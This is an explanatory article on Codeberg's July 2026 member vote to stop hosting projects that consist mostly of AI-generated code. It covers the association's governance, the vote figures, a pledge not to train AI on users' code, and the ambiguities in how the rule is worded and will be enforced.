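# Codeberg's July 2026 vote to ban mostly AI-generated projects

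## What Codeberg is and the terms the dispute uses

In July 2026 the members of Codeberg e.V., the German nonprofit association that runs the code-hosting website Codeberg, voted to stop hosting projects that consist mostly of AI-generated code. Codeberg announced on July 23 that 358 members had voted in favor and 144 against, with 14 abstaining. The members also adopted a ban on cryptocurrency projects and a pledge not to train AI on users' code or data.

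Codeberg is far smaller than GitHub, the dominant code-hosting site, which Microsoft owns. But some widely used projects have moved to Codeberg, a few of them partly to get away from GitHub's AI features. The dispute over the vote is about both AI and what a code host owes the people who rely on it.

### A small project on a forge

Suppose a developer named Mara writes a program that renames photographs by the date she took them. She keeps its files in a repository, a folder with the full history of changes to it. A free program called Git records that history and lets her return to any earlier version.

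Nobody else can use the repository while it is only on Mara's laptop, so she uploads it to a forge, a website where developers store code, track bugs and review each other's changes. GitHub and Codeberg are both forges. A stranger named Tomás tries the program, finds that it crashes on photographs without a date, and reports the bug on the project's page. To fix it himself, he copies the repository, changes four lines and sends Mara a pull request, a proposed change that stays open to comment until she accepts or rejects it. She reads the four lines, asks for a test, and accepts the change. Her review is unpaid work, and it is the first part of the process to come under strain when many poor contributions arrive.

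Codeberg drafts its own rules in the same way. A change to the bylaws, or to the Terms of Use that every user accepts, begins as a pull request against a public document. In 2019, Codeberg reported that the association's 38 active members had approved one such change to the bylaws by 28 votes to none, with 4 abstentions. The new clause on generated code (the "AI-code rule") also began as a pull request.

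Mara also turns on CI/CD, short for continuous integration and continuous delivery. Each time the code changes, the host's computers build the program, run her tests and, if she wishes, package a new release for people to download. This may take only a minute or two for a small program, but the amount of computing doesn't depend on how many people benefit from it. If Mara changes her code fifty times a day and builds it for twelve kinds of computer, the forge runs six hundred builds a day, even if she is the only person who ever runs the program. Codeberg has this sort of case in mind when it complains of "large ghost projects".

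Codeberg is a service that runs on Forgejo, free software that anyone can use to set up their own forge. A project that leaves Codeberg, willingly or not, can therefore keep using the same tools on another server. Forgejo began in December 2022 as a fork, an independently developed copy, of an older program, Gitea. Codeberg had run on Gitea from the start but broke with it after learning that a company, Gitea Ltd, had existed for months without the community's knowledge.

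### Free licenses and generated code

FLOSS, short for free/libre and open-source software, is software whose license lets anyone use, study, change and share it. "Free" refers to freedom, not price. Letting strangers read the code of Mara's photo program does not by itself make it free software, because copyright law by default reserves copying and modification to the author. She grants those rights to others through a license.

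Some FLOSS licenses require little more than credit. A company could take Mara's program under such a license, improve it and sell the result without sharing the improved code. A copyleft license prevents this by requiring anyone who distributes a changed version to pass on the same freedoms, including access to the source code. Many developers chose copyleft for this reason, which is partly why the argument about AI is heated, since a system trained on copyleft code may reproduce it without the license.

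The systems in question are large language models (LLMs), which have learned from an enormous amount of text, including source code, to write text or code on request. Developers use them in very different ways. Mara might type half a line of code, read the LLM's suggestion for the rest and accept it. She might ask for a forty-line function, read it through and correct two lines. Or she might give the whole job to an agent, an LLM equipped to edit files, run programs and act on error messages. If she asks it for a photo renamer with a graphical interface, the agent can create the files, run the tests, fix what fails and put the finished program online while she is away. Mara could explain every line to Tomás if she had only accepted half-line suggestions, but nobody may have read any of the agent's code.

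People call that last practice vibe coding, which means having an LLM write software from plain-language requests and reading little or none of the code. People also use the term more loosely. The French site Developpez.com, in *Codeberg, l'alternative à but non lucratif à GitHub*, describes vibe-coded projects as ones in which AI produces most or all of an application with limited direct human input. This looser definition depends on how much of the code AI wrote, even if someone read it all afterward. If Mara let an agent write everything and then spent a week going through it line by line, she would not be vibe coding in the strict sense, but her program would still be almost entirely generated.

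The difference matters because Codeberg referred to "vibe-coded" projects in its announcement, while the clause forbids sharing projects that "mostly consist of" code written by generative AI tools. Read literally, the clause covers any project whose code is mostly generated, even if a human checked it carefully.

That share can be hard to state. Armin Ronacher, best known for the web framework Flask, wrote in response to the new terms that he could not assign authorship percentages to his own recent projects. Codeberg conceded in its announcement that developers range from those who now rarely write code by hand to those who delegate only particular tasks. It therefore published informal guidelines with the vote result, listing the kinds of project that the change would probably not affect, those that Codeberg would tolerate, and those that might no longer be welcome.

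### The association behind the site

"e.V." stands for *eingetragener Verein*, a registered association under German law. Wikipedia's *Codeberg* dates the association's founding, with seven members, to September 2018 and the website's opening to January 2019. The founders had been working under the provisional name TeaHub. Codeberg said that about €480 in donations paid for the legal papers and the first servers.

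Their motive was distrust of commercial hosts. The preamble to Codeberg's *Bylaws* describes the paradox that millions of volunteers write free software and then hand control of it to companies, mostly under US law, whose own software outsiders cannot inspect or influence. According to Wikipedia, they chose a European seat partly because members feared that someone acting in bad faith could have a repository in the United States taken down through the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the US law under which copyright holders demand removals.

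Codeberg grew slowly at first and then quickly. A month after launch, the site held 333 repositories. Codeberg's *Monthly Report March 2021* (2021) listed 10,810 repositories and 9,457 users, and its *Monthly Report December 2021* listed 20,219 repositories and 17,634 users. In late 2025, Codeberg counted more than 300,000 repositories and had recently passed 200,000 registered accounts, and the association had 1,208 members. By mid-June 2026, Codeberg had reported 1,691 paying members in a post about its 2026 budget.

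Anyone can open a Codeberg account and host projects for free without joining the association, but only active members can vote. Much of the later resentment came from people who had an account but no membership. Active membership is intended for people who contribute to free software. Supporting members and companies can't vote. The minimum fee is €24 a year for active and supporting members and €100 for companies. Students, pensioners and others of limited means can ask for a reduced rate of €12. The executive board decides on applications and doesn't have to give reasons for rejecting one, but a rejected applicant can appeal to the members' assembly.

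Of the 1,208 members in late 2025, 786 were active, 415 supporting and 7 honorary. Active and honorary members can vote under the bylaws, so there was roughly one voter for every 250 accounts. This ratio overstates the gap between voters and users, because accounts are free and some must be idle. Still, most people with code on Codeberg had no vote in July 2026, and they would have had to join beforehand to get one.

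The general assembly of members is the association's highest body. It meets online once a year, and its tasks include approving the budget and the platform's Terms of Use. Each voting member has one vote. A simple majority decides and a tie counts as a rejection, but a change to the bylaws needs two thirds of the recorded votes. A rule about what users may host is therefore easier to pass or repeal than a change to the bylaws. Once the association has more than 1,000 members, any 100 of them can force an extraordinary assembly between annual meetings by a written request that states their reasons.

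The presidium directs Codeberg between assemblies and carries out the assembly's decisions. Members elect five to eight people to it for two-year terms. The presidium appoints one to three of its own members to one-year terms on an executive board, which runs daily business and is legally responsible for it. For the 2025–2027 term, the members elected eight people, who live in three European countries. Three of them also sit on the board. These eight people have to decide how a sentence in the Terms of Use applies to individual repositories.

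In late 2025 Codeberg had only two part-time employees: Andreas Shimokawa, who looks after the servers and writes software, and Anja Hänel, who had joined that September to do administrative work. Volunteers do most of the rest. Codeberg warns followers that its official social media account is staffed for only a few hours a week.

Codeberg is funded by donations and membership fees. It has no large sponsor, venture capital or major customer, and it considers this a strength because nobody can pressure it by threatening to withdraw funds. Its spending has grown from about €300 in 2019 to a budget that now covers wages. In late 2025, the main site ran on three servers that Codeberg owned, one of them donated second-hand, in a rented facility in Berlin where another volunteer association supplies the rack space and network. All storage and builds on Codeberg therefore draw on a small shared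 pool of money and hardware, which helps explain why members discuss each other's storage use more heatedly than one would expect of GitHub's customers.

The founders wrote into the bylaws that Codeberg should avoid depending on outside proprietary services, but it has not entirely managed to. On November 18, 2026, the address codeberg.org stopped working. Codeberg reported that the domain had vanished from its account at NameSilo, the company through which it had registered the name, and which had suspended it. According to Linuxiac's *Codeberg Domain Suspended by NameSilo, Disrupting Open-Source Projects* (2026), the failure cut developers off from the repositories of the Zig programming language, the Linux distribution Gentoo and Forgejo itself, among others. Codeberg considered switching to its spare address, codeberg.eu, but decided against it, partly because developers would have had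 to change the address in every copy of their repositories. The outage lasted some hours. heise online's *GitHub-Alternative gesperrt* (2026) traced it to what was apparently an email from the United States, so being based in Berlin had not protected Codeberg from the kind of removal its founders feared.

### What Codeberg already refused

Codeberg has always limited what it hosts. Its bylaws commit the association to promoting the "creation, collection, distribution and preservation" of free software and free content, and allow it to spend money only on that purpose. Its conditions for users follow from this. The basic requirement in Codeberg's *Frequently Asked Questions*, as they stood five days before the July announcement, is that people who publish work on the site put a free license on it. Codeberg tells companies that want private hosting for their products to install Forgejo on their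 own machines. It refuses payment for hosting proprietary code, on the grounds that such a business could endanger its nonprofit status and would take time away from free projects.

Codeberg tolerates private repositories, which only their owner and invited people can see, as a convenience. A contributor to free software may keep up to 100 MB of private material, such as notes or a side project, and may have more if a free project strictly needs it, for instance to prepare a security fix before attackers learn of the flaw. Codeberg explicitly advises people who don't contribute to free software to use another host.

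Codeberg also limits resource use. In October 2024 it announced default storage quotas to make abuse easier to fight and leave more room for free software, and it later put them into effect. A project that expects to use more than 750 MiB for its Git history, more than 1.5 GiB for packages and attachments, or a lot of CI/CD should ask first. Codeberg switched off automatic mirroring too, which keeps a repository in sync with a copy on another site. People who were only trying out Codeberg had set up mirrors and then left, and the abandoned copies kept using disk space and traffic.

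In practice Codeberg applied these rules loosely. Until late 2025 the Terms of Use accepted only licenses approved by the Free Software Foundation or the Open Source Initiative, two organizations that maintain lists of acceptable software licenses. Taken literally, that excluded personal blogs under Creative Commons licenses that are free but meant for text. Codeberg quietly let such blogs stay, and the assembly eventually agreed on its own definition, which covers them. Codeberg also admits that its private-storage rule is imprecise, and it judges most cases individually. It was therefore already combining strict written terms with lenient, case-by-case enforcement well before anyone proposed a clause about AI.

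Supporters of the vote can fairly cite this history when critics describe Codeberg as a neutral utility that suddenly began choosing which projects to host. Critics can cite the same answers, in which Codeberg promised "every free/libre software project" equal chances and the resources it needs, and set no fixed quota for legitimate uses. A developer who read that page in the spring of 2026, put a free license on a program and stayed within the storage limits had good reason to think the program was welcome. The older conditions concerned the license, the audience and the load on the servers, not how the author had produced the code.

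## How the July 2026 vote was run

Pull request 1253, which proposed the AI-code rule, was titled "ToU extension to prohibit LLM-extrusions". "ToU" stands for Terms of Use, and "extrusion" is a scornful word for a language model's output. The ballot had a plainer title, "Disallow vibe-coded projects", and asked members whether they agreed to the changes in the pull request, so they were voting on the clause's exact wording rather than on AI in general.

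Codeberg did not say who proposed the ban when it announced the result. Under the bylaws, any member can submit a motion to the assembly, even a supporting member without a vote, so the proposal could have come from the presidium or from a single member who holds no office.

### From pull request to result

Codeberg's bylaws set most of the timetable. The presidium must invite members to the annual assembly at least six weeks ahead and include the agenda and the motions received so far. Members can submit more motions until two weeks before the meeting. After that, the assembly has to agree to take up a motion. An older version of the bylaws required motions four weeks ahead. The later deadline gives members more time to write motions, but it can halve the time others have to read them.

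The announcement doesn't give the date of the 2026 assembly, but the most likely time is late June or the first days of July. The assembly came before the 14-day vote, which ended on July 22 and so opened around July 8, and the bylaws recommend meeting in the first half of the year. If the assembly was on July 1, invitations had to go out by May 20 and motions had to arrive by June 17.

The presidium could not have adopted the clause alone, since the Terms of Use need the assembly's approval. (The older version of the bylaws didn't name the Terms of Use and referred only to the association's "rules of procedure" in general.) Approval takes a simple majority, with no minimum attendance. The invitation to a vote on changing the bylaws must include the old and new wording, but the bylaws don't require this for changes to the Terms of Use.

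Accounts differ on how much discussion took place. Codeberg wrote that members discuss proposals live and vote on them later. One voting member recalled only a short presentation of each proposal and a few minutes of questions. According to this member, the text was already final, so people could ask what it meant but couldn't change it. The member asked about server load, which the presenters had brought up, and got an answer about crawlers, programs that automatically fetch web pages, often to collect training data for LLMs. The member had wanted to know whether generated projects themselves burdened the servers, but admitted to phrasing the question badly.

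This account relies on one member's memory of the meeting, but it fits the bylaws, which have no rules on amending a motion during the assembly and leave the details of voting to separate election regulations. Yet the ballots went out after the meeting, so in principle there was time to revise the text in response to the questions before sending it to members. The same member thought the pull request comments were a better place for a structured discussion than the meeting.

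The bylaws require a remote vote on motions that affect members' rights or obligations, and voters must receive the papers at least two weeks before voting closes. Codeberg gave them 14 days, the minimum. Each voter received an access token for the online poll by email and could agree, disagree or abstain. Voters did not have to attend the assembly, so some had heard the presentation and questions while others had only the email and the pull request to go on. The announcement gives no attendance figure.

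Codeberg emailed tokens to voters in 2026, as it had for its first official poll in 2019. In the 2026 email, it promised that the system would store no voting slips and would only add one to a counter, and that no log would connect a token with a person or an IP address. This protects voters well on a subject that bitterly divides free-software developers. It also leaves nothing to recount, and nobody can find out later whether, for instance, the maintainers of large projects voted differently from everyone else.

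### What 516 ballots show

Members cast 516 ballots, including 14 abstentions. Codeberg put turnout at around 50 percent of active members, which implies about 1,030 eligible voters. The majority is therefore a smaller share of active members than of ballots cast.

| Group | Size | The 358 votes in favor as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Voters who chose a side | 502 | 71.3% |
| Everyone who cast a ballot | 516 | 69.4% |
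| Members entitled to vote | about 1,030 | about 35% |
| Paying members of all kinds, mid-June 2026 | 1,691 | 21% |
| Registered accounts, late 2025 | more than 200,000 | less than 0.2% |

The figure of 1,030 eligible voters is approximate because it depends on Codeberg's estimate that turnout was "around 50%". In late 2025 the association had 793 people with a vote, counting honorary members, and 516 ballots would have been a turnout of 65 percent. If Codeberg's estimate is right, the electorate grew by about 240 people between then and the vote. That is plausible, because total membership rose by 40 percent between late 2025 and mid-June 2026.

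The motion passed by a wide margin among those who voted. A tie would have defeated it, but 107 supporters would have had to switch sides to produce one. The motion would also have met the two-thirds requirement for changing the bylaws, since it got 358 votes and needed 344 if abstentions count. The half of the membership that didn't vote probably would not have changed the result. If all of them had voted, about 71 percent would have had to vote against the motion to defeat it.

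Thom Holwerda of the technology site OSnews overstated the result when he reported that over 70 percent of Codeberg's members had voted to ban such projects entirely. That figure counts only those who voted for or against the ban, and its supporters made up about half that share of the members entitled to vote. "Entirely" is also wrong, since the clause covers projects that consist mostly of generated code. Holwerda also took the result as evidence that programmers in general dislike AI. A reader correctly replied under the article that someone who uses an AI assistant every day could have voted for the rule, because it does not ban assistants. The ballot had no place for reasons, so a person worried only about disk space would have ticked the same box as one who wants nothing to do with LLMs.

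The vote is a weaker guide to the views of Codeberg's users than to those of its members. Active members pay for a service they could use for free, so they probably care more than the average user about what the association stands for. Their fees also buy the disks. A developer who generates most of a project with an LLM and just needs somewhere to host it has much less reason to join. This suggests that the voters were more hostile to generated code than users as a whole.

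But users' views on AI may not be far from the members'. In *Codeberg new LLM policy*, a thread on a forum for the Zig programming language, one participant argued that Codeberg's main attraction is being like GitHub without the AI features, so people who choose it already lean against AI. Both this and the opposite view are guesses. Another participant estimated that between half and three quarters of the accounts opened each day belong to casinos, spammers and advertisers. If that is close to true, the number of real people without a vote is much smaller than the number of accounts suggests, though still far larger than 1,030.

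The figures are good evidence of what engaged members wanted but very weak evidence of what everybody else wanted. Codeberg would have learned more by surveying account holders, and it has a way to reach them. In the fall of 2025, it reported that it had emailed all its users about a new privacy policy.

### The pledge not to train AI on users' code

Members voted separately on a statement that Codeberg and its associated services do not and will not use the code or data of projects and users to train AI tools such as LLMs. Codeberg reported that the motion passed but gave no vote count. It called the vote on generated projects "more controversial", which suggests that the statement passed more easily.

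The wording covers only tools whose purpose is to produce output modeled on their training data, not all machine learning. Codeberg could presumably still train a spam filter on old spam accounts, since the filter would only sort things. The statement also declares that the association considers these technologies incompatible with creating and maintaining free software responsibly. Taken at face value, that is a condemnation of much more than the AI-code rule forbids. Members who wanted only the promise about data had to accept this opinion too.

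In practice the pledge changes little. It's FOSS's *Codeberg Has Drawn a Hard Line on Use of AI* describes it as formalizing a promise that the privacy policy already implied. OMG! Ubuntu (2026), another Linux site, remarked that Codeberg was never likely to train models anyway. It had few staff and little hardware with which to do so. The promise may matter more later, if Codeberg grows or someone offers it money for its data. To abandon the promise, its leaders would then have to go against a recorded decision of the members or ask them to withdraw it.

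The pledge binds only Codeberg. Open Source For You's *Codeberg Bans AI-Generated Repositories To Protect Open-Source Commons* (2026) wrongly reported that the vote prohibited harvesting code for AI training and guaranteed that code hosted on the site would never train an AI model. It also misdated the vote to July 23, the day of the announcement. Codeberg can't guarantee how hosted code will be used, because anyone can copy a public repository. It invites people to do so, and the same announcement told readers to run "git clone", the command that downloads a repository with its history. Codeberg objects to the way crawlers request every page of the site, including old versions of files that haven't changed, which slows the service for everyone.

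The pledge that members made in July covers only Codeberg's own conduct, which is all the motion could promise developers who moved from GitHub to keep their code out of training data. If an AI company makes one clean copy of Mara's photo renamer and trains a model on it, that doesn't break the pledge. Whether it violates her license is a separate legal question. A participant in the Zig thread made much the same correction, pointing out that Codeberg has no real way to prevent such training.

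### Who had a say

Someone who had a Codeberg account but no membership in May 2026 could have found the pull request if they had known to look for it. They could probably have commented on it too, since people without a vote did so after the result. They could also have joined the weekly online meetings, which Codeberg opens to everyone on Tuesday evenings. But they couldn't have read the discussion in the members' forum, and they wouldn't have been invited to the assembly or received a ballot. They would most likely have heard about the rule on July 23.

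Many users did hear of it that way. One, who had no project affected by the new rules, conceded in a blog post that an assembly vote was more process than most platforms use, but still disliked finding out afterward along with everyone else. When users came to the pull request with questions, Codeberg closed the discussion and referred them to a chat room on Matrix, an open messaging network. It also locked the thread on the cryptocurrency proposal. The member who had described the assembly saw little point in going to the chat room, because chat is fleeting and the decision was final. A handful of volunteers may well have been unable to moderate a crowd of angry strangers, but the only public place for organized comment closed just as most of the people affected learned that it existed.

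The fullest complaint about secrecy came from Theo, a developer who makes videos about programming. According to *Codeberg bans vibe-coded projects and Theo regrets donating*, a written summary of one of these videos, Theo had moved to Codeberg only weeks earlier, given it thousands of dollars and urged viewers to follow. Theo fully supported the pledge on training but objected that members had deliberated in a forum outsiders can't read, and that only the pull request and some later summaries were public. Codeberg answered that volunteers run it and have no capacity to publish ongoing discussions, and that anyone who wants to influence policy can join. A member of the presidium added that readers don't see Stephen King's drafts and citizens don't see a lawmaker's unfinished bill.

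The comparison with a novel is weak, since nobody has to live by a novel's terms. The bill is a closer comparison, but legislatures generally publish a bill and debate it publicly before voting, so the example supports Theo at least as much as Codeberg. The point about capacity is stronger. Members wrote in the forum expecting only other members to read it, so somebody would have to go through the old threads, ask for permission and remove private details before the threads could be published. Starting a new public thread for each future proposal would take much less work. Sending one email to all users would take even less, though the 2025 email announced a finished policy without asking their opinion.

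Theo also suspected that the forum is private partly because the members' language would embarrass them in public. The proposal linked LLMs to corporations that support war crimes and accused them of burying the web in soulless content. But outsiders could read the proposal, so its wording is poor evidence that anyone was hiding the tone of the debate.

Codeberg has shown that it can consult more widely. It described its 2025 change to the license rules as the outcome of long discussions with members and the wider community. Codeberg had more reason to consult users beforehand on a proposal to turn some of them away, though that discussion would certainly have been less pleasant than the one about licenses.

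A month later, SourceHut, another forge, asked its community about limiting or prohibiting LLMs on its service. About a week after that, SourceHut (2026) announced that it would change its terms, linked to the discussion and encouraged people to read the arguments on both sides. Users could comment before the decision, but SourceHut made it without a user vote, after further internal talks. Theo's preferred model, the public mailing lists where Linux kernel developers argue over changes, has the same limit, because anyone can read the argument but the maintainers decide. Codeberg gave about a thousand people a binding vote but gave everyone else very little notice. It could have held an open discussion as well as the vote, and its bylaws don't prevent it from doing so next time.

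Codeberg's main reply to the critics is that membership is open and cheap. The summary of Theo's video puts the fee at $12 a year, which is close to the reduced rate. Even the ordinary fee is small for most professional developers. But the board can reject applicants, and some people want to know what their host is planning without joining a German association. Theo still decided to apply and argue the case as a member.

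A later assembly can reverse the decision by the same simple majority. If everyone who voted in July voted the same way again, 215 new members opposed to the rule would be enough to repeal it, and their minimum fees would total €5,160 a year. The association gained more than twice that many members between late 2025 and mid-June 2026. Supporters of the rule could also recruit, and the board might scrutinize a sudden wave of applications. Opponents can bring a motion to the 2027 assembly or gather the 100 signatures needed to call an extraordinary one sooner. Unless the rule is repealed, users without a vote must rely on how Codeberg chooses to apply it. Ronacher accepts that the process was democratic but denies that a vote makes the decision a good one.

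## What the rule says and how it is to be enforced

Members approved a clause under which users "must not share projects that mostly consist of code written by 'generative AI'-tools", with Claude and OpenAI Codex given as examples of such tools. The stated reasons are unclear copyright status and weak safeguards against harmful code. The clause is point 2.7 of the Terms of Use, as It's FOSS noted, in the same list as the requirement of a free license. Codeberg did not define the quoted terms in the clause or in its announcement, so its moderators have to decide what they mean.

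### The wording

The clause restricts sharing, so a developer may generate any amount of code on her own laptop. A public repository clearly counts as sharing. A private repository that nobody else can open probably doesn't, but a large generated program there would usually break Codeberg's limits on private material.

"Share" also covers people who had no part in generating the code. To send Mara a pull request, Tomás has to make a public copy of her repository. If an LLM wrote most of her program, he is sharing a mostly generated project too, even though he typed his four lines by hand. Anyone who keeps a public mirror of such a program is doing the same. Codeberg is very unlikely to pursue Tomás, but the wording doesn't exempt him. SourceHut avoided this problem by limiting its later ban to "original" content, so its users can still host a copy of the Linux kernel.

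The word "projects" is less precise than "repositories". If a game has a handwritten engine in one repository and a generated level editor in another, the game as a whole may be only 20 percent generated, even though the editor is entirely generated. A game with 400 MB of hand-painted artwork and 2 MB of code does not "mostly consist of" generated code by size, even if an LLM wrote all the code. A website full of generated articles contains hardly any code, so the clause doesn't seem to apply to it. Members who wanted Codeberg to ban all generated material got a narrower rule.

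"Written by" is easy to apply when an agent creates a whole file from an instruction. It is harder to apply when a developer writes a function and has an LLM translate it into another programming language, or when an LLM writes a function and the developer then changes half its lines. The clause presumably excludes older tools that produce code by fixed rules, such as parser generators, which turn a short description of a file format into thousands of lines of code but are not considered generative AI. The rule names two services only as examples, so a model running on the developer's own computer also counts.

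The clause has no exception for code that a human has read, tested and understood. Borisov pointed this out in *Codeberg Git Hosting Platform Bans Projects Mostly Written by Generative AI* and concluded that the deciding factor appears to be who produced the code, whatever its author did with it afterward. Open Source For You instead described the ban as covering generated code "lacking human oversight". The mistake is understandable, because Codeberg complained in its announcement about projects generated without meaningful human oversight, and the ballot title referred to vibe-coded projects. But users have to follow the clause, and a developer who trusted the magazine could spend a month reviewing generated code, believing this made the project acceptable.

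Other paraphrases changed the threshold. *Codeberg Bans Cryptocurrency And LLM-Generated Code Projects* (Posch, 2026) first described the banned code as "largely or fully machine-generated", which is close to the clause, and then as "substantially generated". The second description could include a project that is one-third generated, which the clause doesn't forbid.

### Ways to measure "mostly"

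In ordinary use "mostly" means more than half, but the clause leaves open what to count. Suppose Mara's photo renamer has grown to 5,000 lines. She wrote 1,500 of them by hand, including the part that works out when a photograph was taken. An agent wrote the other 3,500, which make up the graphical interface, the translations and the tests. These invented figures give four different answers:

| What to count | By hand | With the agent | Generated share |
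|---|---|---|---|
| Lines in the current version | 1,500 | 3,500 | 70% |
| Commits (recorded changes) | 180 | 20 | 10% |
| Features | 8 | 4 | 33% |
| Hours of Mara's work | 120 | 10 | 8% |

The program is mostly generated only if we count lines. Counting lines also best fits the words "consist of", and Git can help because one of its commands shows which commit last changed each line. But Git records whose account made the commit, not who or what typed the code. And if Mara runs a tool that re-indents every file, all 5,000 lines will appear to date from then.

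A line count also gives a line of repetitive test code the same weight as a line from the clever part of the program. Some projects leave tests out for this reason. *[RFC] LLVM AI tool policy*, a proposal put to the developers of the LLVM compiler toolkit, encourages newcomers to keep their first contributions below 150 added lines, not counting tests. If 2,000 of Mara's generated lines are tests, excluding them leaves 1,500 generated lines out of 3,000, which is exactly half and so not "mostly". She could also copy a handwritten library of 20,000 lines into the repository, as many developers do for convenience. The generated share would then fall from 70 to 14 percent without any change to her own code.

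Commits are a poor measure because their number depends on how often the author chooses to commit. The agent in this example made 20 large commits. If it had made 300 small ones, the generated share of commits would have been 62 percent for an identical program. Features are closer to what users care about, but there is no clear way to decide whether a graphical interface is one feature or ten.

Measuring by human effort best fits Codeberg's stated concern for human collaboration, but nobody outside the project can check it. It can also penalize careful review. If Mara spends 150 hours reviewing the agent's code instead of 10, the time she spends on generated code rises to 56 percent of her total hours, and the program counts as "mostly generated". If review counted as human work instead, almost any reviewed project would pass, which would in effect add an exception for reviewed code that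 the clause doesn't contain.

All four rows depend on someone being able to separate AI-generated work from human work. Developers who pass a function back and forth with an LLM until it works often can't do this, which is why Ronacher wanted a clearer line. Codeberg has not chosen a measure, and its informal guidelines avoid the problem by hardly mentioning the generated share.

### The informal guidelines

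Codeberg published three lists with the result and called them "early, but informal". In shortened form they are:

| Codeberg's expectation | Projects and users on the list |
|---|---|
| Unlikely to be affected | Projects with an active community that maintains them; projects with a significant history from before LLMs; maintainers who accepted generated contributions from others, if the project doesn't otherwise use LLMs heavily |
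| Discouraged but probably tolerated | Side projects and experiments that use few resources; specific tools and scripts that would be unlikely to find a community anyway |
| Perhaps no longer welcome | Projects that agents create autonomously; projects written and maintained with heavy use of LLMs; projects using far more storage or CI/CD than their people could have needed by hand; projects closely tied to LLMs, such as generated tools for using them; users who send generated contributions to projects that forbid them |

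One common worry was that developers would have to investigate every pull request in case an LLM had written it. The first list doesn't require this, and it allows them to knowingly accept generated contributions. A few such contributions wouldn't make a project "mostly" generated under the clause.

In other places, the lists don't match the clause. A long history may protect a project, for example, even though its age has no bearing on what it consists of. Codeberg gave no date for the start of the LLM era. Mid-2021, when GitHub previewed its Copilot assistant, and late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, are both reasonable choices. The lists also overlap. A program with hundreds of contributors whose maintainers now leave most of the coding to agents belongs on both the first list and the third, and Codeberg didn't explain which prevails. The community would probably keep it, given how much of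 the announcement is about collaboration, but that is a guess.

The third list goes beyond the clause in two places. It includes sending generated pull requests to projects that ban them, but the clause covers shared projects, so it can't apply to a sender who hosts nothing on Codeberg. The list also includes projects tied to LLMs, a category based on what a program is for. The example given is a generated tool, but a handwritten one could be just as closely tied to LLMs.

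Jarkko Sakkinen, a developer who posts on the Linux kernel community's social network, has such a project. Puu OS is a desktop operating system that includes software for running LLMs locally. Sakkinen had spent at least five months assembling it by hand and wanted to keep it off GitHub, partly to avoid attracting AI enthusiasts. The wording of the clause plainly allows Puu OS, but the third list makes its status doubtful, so Sakkinen asked Codeberg before publishing. Sakkinen had already divided earlier work along the lines of the policy, with plugins for an AI tool on GitHub and handwritten experiments on Codeberg. Much of the plugin code was handwritten too, and the clause did not require moving it to another host, but Sakkinen did so to be on the safe side.

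Members voted on the clause but not on the lists. Codeberg can revise the lists quickly, while changing the clause requires the assembly. The lists are therefore easy to improve as cases come in, but they are a weak basis for planning. For example, the binding clause forbids a project that is 75 percent AI-generated, even though Codeberg calls trouble for its maintainer "unlikely" in a blog post.

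### Three invented projects

A catalog program for small libraries began in 2019 and had 10,000 handwritten lines when its maintainers started using an agent. The agent has since added 30,000 lines, mostly tests and support for other libraries' file formats. The program is now 75 percent generated, so it breaks the rule if measured by lines. It is probably still safe because of its history, and would be safer if librarians reported bugs and sent fixes. An identical program started in 2025 would not have that history, and could end up on the third list if it had only one developer and few users.

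There is a case for treating long-maintained projects and new ones differently. Six years of maintenance is decent evidence that somebody cares about a program and will keep fixing it, and a new project doesn't have that record yet. But age is only a rough sign of care, and it can be faked, because Git lets people put any date on a commit. Codeberg can be sure of a project's age only if the project has been on Codeberg or another public site for long enough.

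The second project is an 800-line script, written entirely by an LLM, that converts one bank's statements into a format that an accounting program can read. The clause forbids it on every measure except perhaps human effort, but Codeberg would probably tolerate it as a specific tool that was never going to attract a community. Hosting it would take very little storage. At 40 characters a line, the script takes up about 32 KB, and some 24,000 such scripts would fit in one project's default allowance for Git history.

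Still, this script is the kind of "generated single-use software that no one else will ever look at" that Codeberg said it doesn't want to store. Codeberg thus rejects such software in principle but tolerates it in practice a few paragraphs later in the announcement, probably because removing thousands of harmless scripts would take volunteers a lot of time and save little disk space.

For the third project, suppose an agent writes 25,000 lines of software for home weather stations and its one developer, Jonas, spends two months reading and correcting them. He has fifteen users, and his changes trigger 120 builds a day. An LLM wrote most of the code, so the clause forbids the project however well Jonas knows it. The guidelines also count against him because he used LLMs heavily and used more computing than one person coding by hand could have needed, and they give him no credit for his review.

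Jonas can improve his position more easily by cutting back his builds. If he builds for only two kinds of computer once a week, the project starts to look like a side project that uses few resources, which Codeberg would probably tolerate. He couldn't be sure, because the project would still be written with heavy use of LLMs. The change would reduce the load on the servers without changing the code. Going by Codeberg's stated intentions, a small generated project is in less danger than a large one, and careful review matters mainly if it helps a project win a community.

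### Enforcement by hand

Codeberg ruled out a mass deletion "within days" and said its moderators would work out how to apply the rule from example cases, rather than begin by compiling a complete list of repositories to remove. People who recognize their projects on the third list "don't need to move right away", and Codeberg set no deadline. OMG! Ubuntu's *Codeberg members vote to ban AI-generated code* (2026) warns, in more alarming terms than Codeberg's, that existing repositories built by autonomous agents "aren't safe", which may prove right in the long run.

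These promises are limited, since "within days" leaves open what happens after a year. Codeberg also wrote that it would not spend a "significant" amount of time and resources on automatic scanning, which is weaker than promising not to scan. In an evening, a volunteer could write a script that searches every public repository for commits naming an LLM as co-author, and that would arguably be consistent with the announcement. SourceHut went further, ruling out automated detection on its own service and relying on an honor system.

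Without scanning, moderators must learn of projects in other ways. Open Source For You reported that enforcement would depend on "community flagging". Codeberg didn't use that phrase, but the inference is sensible. A Codeberg member in the discussion *Codeberg new LLM policy* also expected moderators to learn of projects mostly through user reports, and saw no harm in that because users care what the site hosts. Another participant expected action only against major offenders. A third thought the rule simply gives Codeberg a policy to cite when a project causes problems.

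Codeberg can also find candidates by checking how much storage each repository takes and how much building it does, neither of which a developer can hide. If moderators reviewed the heaviest 0.1 percent of 300,000 repositories, they would have 300 to check, which would take 50 hours at ten minutes each. Many will be handwritten projects with good reasons for their size. But the method would find Jonas and pass over the bank script, in line with the guidelines.

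User reports will be less consistent, because they depend on who looks at a project and whether that person likes its author. Codeberg described people who had put real effort into analyzing a bug and were then accused of using an LLM. Until now, such an accusation has meant embarrassment and time spent arguing. Now the accused could also lose a repository, and someone with a grudge has a new kind of complaint to file. The announcement doesn't describe a standard of proof or an appeal process.

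An accused developer can offer a history of small changes, share old drafts and explain why the code works as it does. The explanation is probably the most useful to a moderator with half an hour to spare, but it tests understanding, so a developer who generated all the code and then studied it would also pass.

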